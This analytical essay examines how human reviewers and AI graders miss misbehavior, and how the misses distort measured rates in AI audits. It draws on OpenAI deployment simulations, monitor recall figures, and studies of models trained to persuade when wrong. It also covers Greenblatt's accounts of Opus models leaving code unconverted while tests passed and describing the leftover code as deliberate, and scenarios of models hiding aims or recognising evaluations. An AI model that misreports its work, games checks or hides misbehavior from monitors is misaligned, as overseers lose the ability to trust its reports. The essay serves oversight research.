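The point about limited time is more persuasive in general than in this case. Someone with three minutes can still look up a name or a quotation, but the reward model had no source to check. Wen and colleagues also wrote that the task-specific reward imitated the judgments of people who had worked without time limits. Chandna and colleagues add that in the earlier study that produced those judgments, people who hadn't read the whole story had other help, such as debates between models and a tool that verified quotations.

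Still, the set-up may resemble some real training more than its critics acknowledge. A person rating a coding agent's final report may see none of the files or commands behind it. Similarly, the reward model judged arguments about a story without access to the story. Neither group tried to find out how often developers collect ratings under such conditions.

### What the reviewers' labels still support

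The critique is about how the models came to write their outputs. It doesn't challenge the labels people gave those outputs, which are the part of the experiment most relevant to auditing.

Even before reinforcement learning, reviewers approved 41% to 47% of the wrong answers in the reading task and about 30% of the wrong programs. Someone guessing between two options would approve about half of the wrong answers, so the reading figure mainly shows that reviewers had little ability to check answers against a long passage in three minutes. The programming figure is stronger evidence for the second premise, because those reviewers were experienced and could run the code.

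The later miss rates in the reading task, 65% and 70%, are good evidence for the first premise. Reviewers would have done better by guessing. They had the passage in front of them, yet many more of them accepted the same wrong answer when it came with a better argument. These rates measure how reviewers responded to the outputs, so they would be equally valid if a person had written the arguments.

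These outputs may be unusual, though, because most came from a model that hadn't seen the part of the story it was writing about and so had to invent or stretch its evidence. Errors from a model that has read the whole text and misunderstood it could be easier or harder to catch. The rates can therefore serve as example values in a calculation of how much misbehavior an audit misses, but they are poor estimates.

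The claim that standard preference training causes the increase is much less secure. A partial replication didn't reproduce the result from one reading set-up, the other reading set-up shares its main flaws, and the programming set-up didn't use learned preferences. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. They question how strongly the incentive affects models when developers train on annotators' ratings in the usual way.

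The shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues provide some independent support, although their simulated raters couldn't check the advice either. In all of this work, results improved when rewards were based on better evidence, whether the true answer, the full story or the outcome of a purchase. This suggests that the danger depends heavily on what raters can see.

Researchers could settle the dispute by combining the two groups' work. They would train a model with the full story available to everyone, then show human reviewers its wrong answers from before and after training without saying which were which. If reviewers still missed more of the wrong answers from after training, the original claim would hold under much fairer conditions, even if the model had also become more accurate.

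## How missed cases lower a measured misbehavior rate

An audit counts the outputs that reviewers flag. Some of these contain misbehavior and the rest are false alarms, so

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate.

For the invented audit at the start, this gives 10% × 70% + 90% × 1% = 7.9%.

False alarms raise the measured rate, so it is too low only if misses outnumber them. Good outputs usually far outnumber bad ones, so even a small false alarm rate can offset many misses or make the measured rate too high. The table shows how small a false alarm rate can offset the misses of a reviewer with 70% sensitivity.

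| True rate | Misses per 100,000 outputs | False alarm rate that would offset them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000 | 3.3% |
| 2% | 600 | 0.61% |
| 0.1% | 30 | 0.03% |

Wrongly flagging acceptable content can raise a measured violation rate, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They estimate the share of Pinterest views that go to posts that break the site's rules. If 0.1% of views are violations and the labeler wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of what it flags is acceptable, and the measured rate is nearly double the true one. We therefore can't assume that a published rate is too low just because reviewers miss things, especially when the misbehavior is rare.

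Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate).

Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes its use with language models as graders. An auditor estimates the grader's sensitivity and false alarm rate on a smaller set of outputs with reference labels, then applies the correction to the full audit. The correction doesn't work if the grader flags good and bad outputs at the same rate, because it divides by the difference between those two rates, which is then zero.

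### Trends that are wrong

A model can appear to improve because its reviewers got worse at catching misbehavior. Suppose the true misbehavior rate stays at 2% while the share of cases reviewers catch falls from 70% to 50%. If reviewers raise no false alarms, the measured rate falls from 1.4% to 1.0%, and the model seems to misbehave 29% less often.

The measured rate can also fall while misbehavior becomes more common. In the last row of the table, the true rate has risen to 3% while sensitivity has fallen to 40%.

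| | True rate | Sensitivity | Measured rate, no false alarms | Measured rate, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 70% | 1.4% | 2.38% |
| Sensitivity falls | 2% | 50% | 1.0% | 1.98% |
| Sensitivity falls and misbehavior rises | 3% | 40% | 1.2% | 2.17% |

A steady false alarm rate raises all the measured rates but doesn't correct the direction of either trend. It can also make a poor audit look accurate. The measured rate of 1.98% is almost exactly right, even though the reviewer missed half of the misbehavior and about half of the flagged outputs are acceptable.

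Without false alarms, the measured rate falls while the true rate rises if sensitivity shrinks by a larger factor than the true rate grows. If the true rate rises from 2% to 3%, for example, the measured rate falls if sensitivity drops from 70% to below about 47%. With a constant false alarm rate, the same rule applies to the difference between sensitivity and the false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate changes too, the auditor has to use the full formula. For example, if it rose from zero to about 0.21% while the true rate rose from 2% to 3% and sensitivity fell from 70% to 40%, the measured rate would stay at 1.4%.

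Low sensitivity distorts comparisons much less when it is the same for every group. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) used a model judge that raised few false alarms but missed many answers that human readers considered aligned with the state's position. The paper says its overall rate of 10.91% should be read as "at least 10.91%." It also shows that comparisons between groups of answers are nearly unaffected if the judge catches the same share of cases in each group, because the unknown sensitivity almost cancels out. An auditor comparing a model with its successor would have to make the same assumption, which the selection argument gives a reason to doubt.

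### Fixing the obvious errors first

An audit's overall sensitivity, the share of errors its reviewers catch, can fall even if no error becomes harder to spot, because it depends on the mix of errors in the sample. Suppose a model makes 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 30%. Overall, they catch 78%. If the developers then fix 60 of the obvious errors and reviewers still catch the same share of each kind, overall sensitivity falls to 60%.

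| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | All errors | Errors caught | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 20 | 100 | 72 + 6 = 78 | 78% |
| After | 20 | 20 | 40 | 18 + 6 = 24 | 60% |

True errors fall by 60%, but measured errors fall by 69%, so the audit overstates the improvement. Reviewers now miss 16 errors instead of 22, but the share of errors they miss has risen from 22% to 40%.

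Measured errors can also fall when actual errors rise. If the subtle errors had meanwhile increased from 20 to 90, the total would have risen from 100 to 110. Reviewers would have caught only 45 of them, so measured errors would have fallen by 42%.

Correcting the rate based on the old mix of errors doesn't solve this. An auditor who still assumed 78% sensitivity would estimate 31 errors from the 24 caught, when there are 40. Developers have reason to fix obvious errors first, since those are the ones they hear about, so a sensitivity estimate may go out of date as a model improves.

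Corrections in practice often depend on such an assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated how often different reviewers of the same scientific paper raised similar points. It measured a model judge's sensitivity (87%) and specificity (97%) on a set built around AI reviews, then used those figures to correct the rate for pairs of human reviews too. This assumes that the judge is equally accurate on human pairs, which the paper calls plausible but untested. Dobi and colleagues reduce the problem by checking a random subsample of the same posts they use to estimate the rate, so the check reflects the current mix of posts.

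Training may have changed the mix in this way in Wen and colleagues' programming task, where incorrect programs came to contain fewer of the mistakes reviewers looked for first.

Graders can also be much better at catching some kinds of error than others. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automated judge was better at detecting errors visible in a single reply, such as a made-up statistic, than errors that depended on the whole conversation, such as an item in the cart that the customer hadn't ordered. If developers fixed only the errors this judge detected, most of the remaining errors would involve several turns.

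The same system had an automated gate that was supposed to stop bad versions of the agent. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the gate reported no failures, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate missed them mostly because it reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, and not to the judge's notes. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. An audit's sensitivity therefore depends on the whole procedure, because a problem that a reviewer spots doesn't affect the measured rate if the form has nowhere to record it or nobody counts the answer.

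A measured rate of zero is also impossible to correct. If there are no false alarms, either the agent has no defects or the gate catches none, and in the second case the formula becomes zero divided by zero. When the gate flags some failures, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the true rate is three to six times the measured rate. This estimate is rough because, in the batch where they measured the gate's sensitivity directly, it had caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, which is compatible with a sensitivity from 6% to 55%.

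### Rare misbehavior may be missed more often

Reviewers might also catch a smaller share of misbehavior because it has become rarer. Most of the evidence comes from visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in baggage scans. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If there were no false alarms, the measured rate of targets would have fallen from 46.5% to 0.7%, making them seem 66 times rarer when they were actually 50 times rarer.

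Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The effect was not reliably smaller in professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, than in novices. The average effect may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

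The effect was stronger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Auditors rarely get such feedback, and without it the opposite can happen. Caruso and colleagues describe categorization experiments in which people without feedback widened a category as clear examples of it became rare. If auditors did this with deception, they would start flagging borderline cases once blatant ones became rare, and the measured rate would fall less than the true rate.

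*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested both possibilities with experts and novices who had to tell cancerous blood cells from normal ones. According to Caruso and colleagues, both groups became more reluctant to report rare cancerous cells when they got feedback, but rarity made no significant difference when they didn't. I would therefore not assume that rarity greatly lowers auditors' sensitivity. Judging a transcript is arguably closer to categorization than to visual search, and none of these studies involved AI-generated text.

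### A classifier scored on the reviewers' labels

A classifier doesn't get tired or run out of time, but developers usually estimate its sensitivity by comparing its results with human labels. Misbehavior that both the classifier and the human labelers miss therefore doesn't lower the estimate.

Suppose a sample contains 100 real cases of misbehavior and reviewers recognize 60 of them.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it | Total |
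|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers recognized the case | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Reviewers missed the case | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| All real cases | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The classifier caught 50 of the 60 known cases, so its developers report a sensitivity of 83%. Its true sensitivity is 55%. The developers count the 35 cases that both the reviewers and the classifier missed as correct passes, and the 5 cases that only the classifier caught as false alarms.

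The correction formula can't recover the cases the reviewers missed. Suppose the 100 real cases are spread among 10,000 outputs, a true rate of 1%, and the classifier flags 55 of them and no good outputs. The measured rate is 0.55%. Correcting it with the apparent sensitivity and false alarm rate gives 0.60%, the same rate the reviewers would have found by labeling every output themselves.

The apparent sensitivity is too high here because the misses overlap. If the classifier had caught 55% of the cases in both rows, its apparent sensitivity would have been correct. Medical researchers know this problem well because they often score one imperfect test against another. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the reference test catches half of the infections. A new test that catches 80% of infections appears to catch 80% if its errors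 are unrelated to those of the reference test, but 96% if the two tests tend to miss the same patients.

Wrong reference labels can also make a classifier look worse than it is. In a constructed example from *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, half of the cases labeled positive are really negative. A classifier that catches 80% of the true positives then appears to catch only 50%, because it correctly rejects most of the mislabeled cases. The same could happen to a classifier that reads an agent's command log if the reviewers who supplied the labels saw only the final report and wrongly marked accurate reports as misleading.

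A classifier and human reviewers seem likely to miss the same cases when the classifier learned from the reviewers' labels or sees the same limited evidence. The labeling procedure can also cause shared misses. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labeling form showed people the model judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls their labels toward that verdict.

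### An estimate that moved from 50% to 83%

*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, October 2026), a detector audit, shows how much an estimate of sensitivity can depend on a few human labels. The researchers gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong result. They wanted to count "quiet replacements," in which the agent uses the correct value without rerunning the calculation or saying that the calculator was wrong. This isn't necessarily misbehavior, but an evaluator may want to know when an agent silently overrides its tools.

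A rule-based detector flagged 1,020 events as quiet replacements and passed 2,148 others. Two annotators then judged 30 events from each group without seeing the detector's labels. They considered some events undecidable, which left 47 usable labels from one annotator and 55 from the other.

The detector caught an estimated 50% of quiet replacements based on the first annotator's labels and 71% based on the second's. The detector had not flagged ten of the cases that the first annotator labeled as quiet replacements. In eight of these, the agent had rerun the same calculation, which the written definition excludes. When Adeniji and colleagues stopped counting those eight as misses, the first estimate rose to 83%.

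Eight labels had such a large effect because the annotators saw only a small sample of the events that the detector had not flagged. The first annotator gave usable labels for 24 of these, so each label stood for about 90 events in the full set. The detector had flagged 32% of all 3,168 events as quiet replacements, while the labels as first recorded imply a rate of about 56%. Leaving out the eight disputed cases lowers that estimate to about 34%, and the second annotator's labels give about the same figure.

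The 83% figure is easier to defend under the written definition, and the second annotator didn't count any of the eight events as quiet replacements. The first annotator and the detector used different definitions, so these events don't count as detector misses. But although the two annotators had similar totals, they agreed on only 24 of the 42 events they both labeled, barely better than chance.

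Seeing the detector's labels may have made people agree with them more often. In an earlier check, one of the researchers reviewed 90 runs with the automatic labels visible and confirmed every label in a single step for 67 of the runs. That reviewer agreed with another detector, which labeled whether an agent had recovered from a wrong result, in all 19 comparable cases. The annotators who couldn't see that detector's labels agreed with it in 17 of 20 and 17 of 18 cases. These differences are small and could have other causes. For example, the researchers had revised that detector after the first review, using some of the same runs.

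### The miss rates from the reading experiment

In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, reviewers missed 41.0% of wrong answers before the model was trained with one of the two rewards and 65.1% afterward. If an audit had these miss rates, no false alarms and a constant true misbehavior rate of 10%, its measured rate would fall from 5.9% to 3.5%. The model would seem to misbehave 41% less often. At the higher miss rate, the true rate could rise to almost 17% before the measured rate returned to 5.9%.

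This is an illustration, not an estimate of what happens in any real audit, because the time limit was short and there is a dispute over the training. The miss rates also leave out any further effect from a change in the mix, because they cover only questions that the model got wrong both times.

It is also unrealistic to assume that those reviewers raised no false alarms. If about half of the model's answers were wrong, the reviewers' overall error rates imply that they also rejected about half of the correct ones. If the true misbehavior rate were 10%, false alarms at that rate would push the measured rate to nearly 50%. An audit of rare misbehavior therefore needs reviewers who almost never flag a good output.

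### When the bias shrinks or reverses

Better tools help reviewers catch more misbehavior, which brings the measured rate closer to the true rate but can make a model look worse. If the true rate stays at 2% and reviewers go from catching 50% of cases to catching 80%, the measured rate rises from 1.0% to 1.6%. An auditor can avoid this false trend by relabeling the old outputs with the new tools. Dobi and colleagues periodically relabel past samples because their policies and labeling instructions change.

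Clearer outputs have the same effect. If a new coding agent lists the tests it skipped, reviewers will catch more of its false claims than they did with an older agent that hid skipped tests. Fixing subtle errors first also makes progress look smaller than it is. In the earlier example, removing 15 of the 20 subtle errors and none of the obvious ones would cut true errors by 15% but measured errors by only 6%.

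Reviewers who are more suspicious catch more misbehavior but also raise more false alarms. Suppose a warning raises reviewers' sensitivity from 50% to 80% and their false alarm rate from zero to 3%. If the true misbehavior rate is 2%, the measured rate rises from 1.0%, half the true rate, to about 4.5%, more than twice the true rate. If the true rate is 30%, the measured rate after the warning is still too low, at about 26%.

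It may be hard to make people miss fewer rare targets without also increasing false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting short periods in which targets were common and people got feedback, and this also increased false alarms.

False alarms can also cancel misses almost exactly. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. Its classifier flagged 26.1% of them. On a validation set of 200, it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the safe ones, which gives a corrected rate of 26.5%. The paper attributes the small correction mainly to the low false alarm rate, but if the classifier had flagged the same 26.1% with no false alarms, the corrected rate would have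 been about 32%. The correction is small because the misses lowered the measured rate by about 4.6 percentage points and the false alarms raised it by about 4.3.

This balance depends on the true rate. If only 5% of the skills had been vulnerable, the same classifier would have given a rate of 9.6%. As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues correct a measured rate when the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of it. They also distrust a sudden rise in a rare violation until they have relabeled the same sample and had experts check the most influential cases.

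The correction needs enough human labels to be useful. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* checked whether items recommended by language models existed in a store's or film site's catalog. For the film catalog, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The formula gives a negative rate, which is impossible, whenever the estimated false alarm rate is higher than the measured rate.

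In the same study, the judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which partly cancelled out, so the 24 wrong labels changed the overall rate by only four percentage points. That might be acceptable to someone who only needs the rate. The wrong labels are a bigger problem for developers who use the flagged outputs to decide what to fix, because some of those outputs are fine and the cases the judge missed aren't included.

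## What published deployment rates can and cannot show about missed cases

The fourth premise is that published misbehavior rates depend, at least indirectly, on reviewers' labels. Some of the most detailed rates come from the deployment simulation that Williams and colleagues at OpenAI described in June 2026. They analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 and tracked 20 categories of misbehavior.

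GPT-5 Thinking assigned all the labels, using a separate prompt for each category. In 11 categories, such as harassment and self-harm, it looked for harmful content. In the other nine, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, it also read the model's chain of thought. Human labels could affect these rates only through OpenAI's earlier work validating the graders for its system cards. The paper doesn't report sensitivity for any of the 20 categories, so readers can't use the correction formula to estimate the true rates.

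### Forecasts checked with the same grader

Williams and colleagues forecast each rate by having the new model reply to conversations from an earlier release and running graders on those replies. They then ran the same graders on the new model's real replies. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight, and finished those for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the results. Across all 60 forecasts, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

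The table shows some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Forecast | Rate after release | Previous model's rate (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 281.2 | 259.1 | 256.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

The measured rate of lying about tools more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase.

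The overall correlation is limited evidence of accuracy because some categories are more than 100 times as common as others, so a forecast that gets the rough order right will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the later rates, but GPT-5.2's rates correlate with them almost as closely, at about 0.87. The researchers' own test also found no significant evidence that their forecasts were better overall than assuming no change (p = 0.66). The simulation was more useful in the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the no-change assumption in 8 of them.

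None of this shows how much misbehavior the grader misses, because the same grader produced both the forecasts and the later rates. Suppose it misses half of the cases in every category and raises no false alarms. The forecasts and the later rates are then both half of what they should be, and the correlation between them is the same as if the grader had missed nothing. The correlation would also be the same if the grader missed 95% of the cases in every category.

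The forecasts can look more accurate when the grader catches some kinds of misbehavior more often than others. Suppose two kinds each occur 200 times per 100,000 replies, and the grader catches 90% of one and 9% of the other. It will report 180 cases of the first and 18 of the second, both in the simulation and after release. The forecast then appears to have correctly predicted a tenfold difference, although the two kinds are equally common.

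Misses would affect the agreement only if the grader caught a different share of cases in simulated replies than in real ones. The simulation forecasts what the grader will flag, and it seems to do so fairly well.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do a calculation while behaving as if it had searched the web. If a user asks for the monthly payment on a loan and gets the right figure, a reviewer who reads only the answer has no reason to object, and redoing the calculation would only confirm the figure. The misbehavior would show up in the record of tool calls, or perhaps in the chain of thought. Williams and colleagues didn't test human reviewers on this behavior, but reviewers who see only the output would probably miss most cases.

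Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran an automated audit for new kinds of misbehavior on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, and concluded that the audit would have found calculator hacking before release. They call this limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity because it concerns only one, relatively common behavior. OpenAI also already knew about that behavior, and the test could not have included any behavior that all of its audits had missed.

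The forecast for GPT-5.4 was about one twentieth of the later rate. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to differences between the simulated and real conditions, so it isn't evidence that the grader missed cases. But it shows that a low forecast can be badly wrong even when the grader is checking for the right behavior.

The researchers' audit of roughly 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. They consider this consistent with no new kind occurring in more than about 3 per 100,000 conversations. This limit depends on their assumption that the audit always notices a new kind of misbehavior that occurs at least ten times in the sample. If the audit noticed only kinds that occurred at least 50 times, the limit would be about 10 per 100,000. A larger sample wouldn't help the audit find a behavior it couldn't recognize at all.

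### Grading without the chain of thought

Outside auditors usually can't see a model's full chain of thought. To find out how much this matters, Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new replies to 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. They estimated misbehavior rates using graders with and without access to the chain of thought, then compared both sets with the rates in real ChatGPT traffic. In the categories where graders normally read the chain of thought, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.5 with it and 3.1 without it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115).

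Reading the chain of thought could still make a substantial difference to how many cases graders miss. Some of the error in both cases probably comes from using old chats in place of current ones. Graders that had read the chain of thought produced the rates from real traffic, so those rates leave out any misbehavior the graders missed. The error factor treats overestimates and underestimates alike, so we can't tell whether graders without the chain of thought missed more cases or raised more false alarms.

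Some categories are defined partly by the chain of thought. A reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the model presents something as true after indicating in its chain of thought that it isn't. This is a sensible way to separate deception from honest mistakes, but the measured rate can fall simply because a model writes down less of its reasoning.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that detecting deceptive or strategic behavior often depends on the model's reasoning revealing its intent, and that future models might reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to hide their intent. OpenAI reported in its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

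### The sensitivities OpenAI has stated

Two OpenAI system cards report how much misbehavior a monitor catches. The first row below is from the GPT-5 card, and the others are about the coding-agent monitor in the GPT-5.5 card.

| Monitor | Share of cases caught | What OpenAI scored it on |
|---|---|---|
| Deception in chats | 84% | An internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations |
| Coding agents, test cases | 100.0% and 99.1% | Two existing test sets, OAI-repo-sabotage and BashArena |
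| Coding agents, serious cases | 97.6% | 21 real transcripts that staff labeled severity 3 |
| Coding agents, borderline cases | 69% | 63 real transcripts that staff labeled borderline severity 3 |
| Coding agents, with the relevant category removed from the monitor's instructions | Less than half | Real severity 3 cases |

If we take the GPT-5 figures at face value, the published deception rates need little correction. With 84% recall and 81% precision, misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, so the rate for o3 changes from 4.8% to 4.6% and the rate for gpt-5-thinking from 2.1% to 2.0%. The improvement between the two models also looks at least partly real. If precision stayed the same, recall would have had to fall from 84% to about 37% to explain the whole difference. That is a steeper relative drop than Wen and colleagues found in any of the three set-ups they tested.

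But these figures may not apply to real traffic. If half of the conversations in OpenAI's test set were deceptive, 81% precision means that the monitor wrongly flagged about 20% of the others. It can't have wrongly flagged such a large share of real traffic, because it flagged less than 5% of o3's responses in total. So either deceptive conversations were a small minority of the test set, or the non-deceptive ones were unusually hard to judge. If the deceptive ones were also atypical, the monitor's recall in real traffic could be quite different from 84%.

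The 97.6% figure for coding agents is based on only 21 transcripts. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each, but repeated runs on one transcript show little about how the monitor would handle others. Even if it had caught all 21 every time, it could still miss up to about 13% of similar cases, at a 95% confidence level. The card also doesn't explain how staff found these transcripts. If they found them mainly among those an earlier version of the monitor had flagged, high recall would be unsurprising.

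The last row of the table is more informative about unexpected misbehavior. OpenAI removed a category, or nearly all detail about it, from the monitor's instructions to test how the monitor handles unlisted misbehavior. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them 3 or higher. Staff mainly review ratings of 3 and 4, so they might never see most of the serious cases of an unfamiliar kind. OpenAI is developing extra stages to send them unusual cases rated 1 or 2.

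In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, the monitor gave a severity 3 rating to 0.01% of outputs from each of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking. This low rate is reassuring about the kinds of misbehavior on the monitor's list, but much less so about other kinds.

### When the grader is better than the people

A grader can also be more sensitive than the people who check it. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a grader with web access to look for factual errors in ChatGPT replies, then asked people to judge the same claims. They agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had.

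This is evidence that people miss errors, but it also counts against a simple version of the fourth premise. A grader that catches errors people overlook can produce a higher rate than they would, and its rate may be closer to the truth. However, the people judged only claims that the grader had picked out, so the check could not reveal errors the grader missed.

Graders can also make a rate too high by raising false alarms. The GPT-5.5 card reports more fabricated facts from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4 Thinking, but OpenAI suspected that some of these were false alarms caused by removing identifying details from the conversations. The removal might have affected one model more than the other, which would distort the comparison as well as the rates.

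OpenAI's rates therefore depend mostly on what a grader can detect in a model's output and reasoning. Human labels are part of the evidence that the grader does this well, so the rates depend on them less directly than the fourth premise implies.

### Greenblatt's report on everyday use

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argues that AI systems are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well. He thinks this is most noticeable in work that is hard to check. His account comes mainly from using two Anthropic models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

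In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the model described the leftover code as a deliberate choice to preserve compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it answered that it hadn't.

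He says that a project often seems to be going well, and he later discovers that much less has been done. This resembles a miss under the earlier working test. In the program conversion, the error was persuasive and hard to verify from the summary and the tests.

Greenblatt also found that AI reviewers often described straightforward work reasonably well, especially if he told them not to trust existing descriptions. But they sometimes accepted false accounts of success, occasionally even after he had told them to look for the exact type of cheating that had occurred. Runs with cheating could accomplish less and still look better, so reviewers' ratings were sometimes poorly correlated with real progress. If this is common, a grader that reads an agent's own account could rank a worse model above a better one.

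He often uses models for very difficult work that is hard to check, and leaves agents running for a long time without supervision, so he expects these problems to be much less common when someone works closely with a model on typical programming tasks. He hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell direct and obviously intentional lies, and in many cases he isn't sure whether the model was misaligned or simply not capable enough.

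He is also fairly optimistic about the specific problems he saw. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that within a year they will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that they will be almost completely gone. Both forecasts are for tasks as demanding for the models of that time as his tasks were for these ones. But he thinks it very likely that similar behavior will persist on tasks that are very hard to check, such as those on which human experts often disagree.

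Greenblatt says Anthropic's system cards had led him to expect much better behavior. He attributes some of the gap to his unusual use of the models and some to Anthropic tuning its models to its own measurements and experience. He suspects that commercial incentives or other biases might explain the rest. His report is good evidence that reviewers miss misbehavior, but he doesn't count how often they were fooled, so it only weakly supports any estimate of the rate.

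OpenAI's simulation can't show whether Greenblatt is right, even setting aside the difference in models. Williams and colleagues excluded traffic from the coding product Codex, from the API that developers use to build their own tools, and from conversations with file attachments. Those exclusions would cover much of the long, hard-to-check work that Greenblatt describes, so misbehavior could be common in that work even if it is rare in ordinary chats.

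### If a model is hiding its misbehavior

Greenblatt doesn't think the behavior he saw was deliberate sabotage. But he considers a more worrying possibility, in which AI systems have aims of their own and behave well to avoid detection. He calls a world with such systems "Lurkville," and one where AI systems behave well and hide nothing "Easyland." The two worlds look the same until someone catches a system hiding its aims.

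This suggests that assessments could be least reliable for the models that are misaligned. Suppose one model misbehaves in 2% of its outputs and hides nothing. An audit catches 80% of these cases and measures a rate of 1.6%. Another model misbehaves in 10% of its outputs but hides this so well that the audit catches only 5% of cases. Its measured rate is 0.5%, so it looks safer than the first. An estimate of the audit's sensitivity based on the first model would be badly wrong for the second.

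A weakness of this argument is that a low measured rate can never count against it, though other evidence can. Greenblatt notes that we could rule out Lurkville if we were confident that AI systems couldn't yet hide their aims without getting caught, for example because they couldn't do enough reasoning in a form people can't read.

A model might also behave well only when it recognizes a test. The simulation reduces this problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell evaluations from real use, it classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests. Astra's results on conventional tests may be harder to interpret. The newsletter Transformer quotes Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, as concluding that Astra's low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment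 because the model recognized evaluations more often.

### Can people still check the work?

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, is more confident about current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he writes that people can still understand what these models are doing by reviewing it directly. He says help from another model is useful for some long, complex transcripts because the models do a lot, not because their work is beyond human understanding. He adds that the misaligned behavior researchers have found so far is easy to detect, since models often state their reasons openly in the chain of thought.

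Known cases are probably easier to detect than unknown ones, since researchers have already detected them. Hubinger's claim about transcripts is stronger because it doesn't depend only on cases that researchers have already found. But he doesn't report testing how many problems people find when they read transcripts.

Hubinger and Greenblatt may disagree less than it seems, because Hubinger's claim is about what people could understand if they reviewed a transcript properly, while Greenblatt describes what people overlook when they rely on summaries and AI reviewers. An audit can miss many cases that a patient expert would catch, just as the programmers missed a silent defect that their tests didn't reach.

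They also both expect oversight to get harder. In the comments on Hubinger's post, a reader suggests that each well-behaved model could monitor a successor that is only slightly smarter. Hubinger agrees that this is the main plan and might work, but he expects the gap between successive models to keep growing. OpenAI's simulation already has such a gap, because GPT-5 Thinking graded every release up to GPT-5.4. Keeping the same grader makes the rates easier to compare, but it could still catch a smaller share of the misbehavior in later releases.

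### Evidence that would separate these views

The most direct test would be to give work that a grader has passed to skilled reviewers who have plenty of time and don't know the grader's verdict. They would judge the work first from the final report alone, then again after examining the full record. If they found few problems even with the record, that would support Hubinger's view that current models are mostly well aligned, at least for the kinds of work in the sample. If they found many problems in the record that they had missed in the report, Greenblatt would be right about ordinary reviewing, but Hubinger could still be right that people can check the work. If they missed problems even after examining the record, and those problems later came to light, Hubinger would be wrong about what people can check.

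Reviewers looking for cases a grader missed would need to read many more random chats than long agent tasks. The grader labeled about 259 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies as misrepresenting completed work. If it had caught only half of the real cases and raised no false alarms, reviewers would have to read about 1,150 of the replies it passed to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. Greenblatt saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of very hard agent task, so a few dozen runs might show whether a grader was missing much of the cheating.

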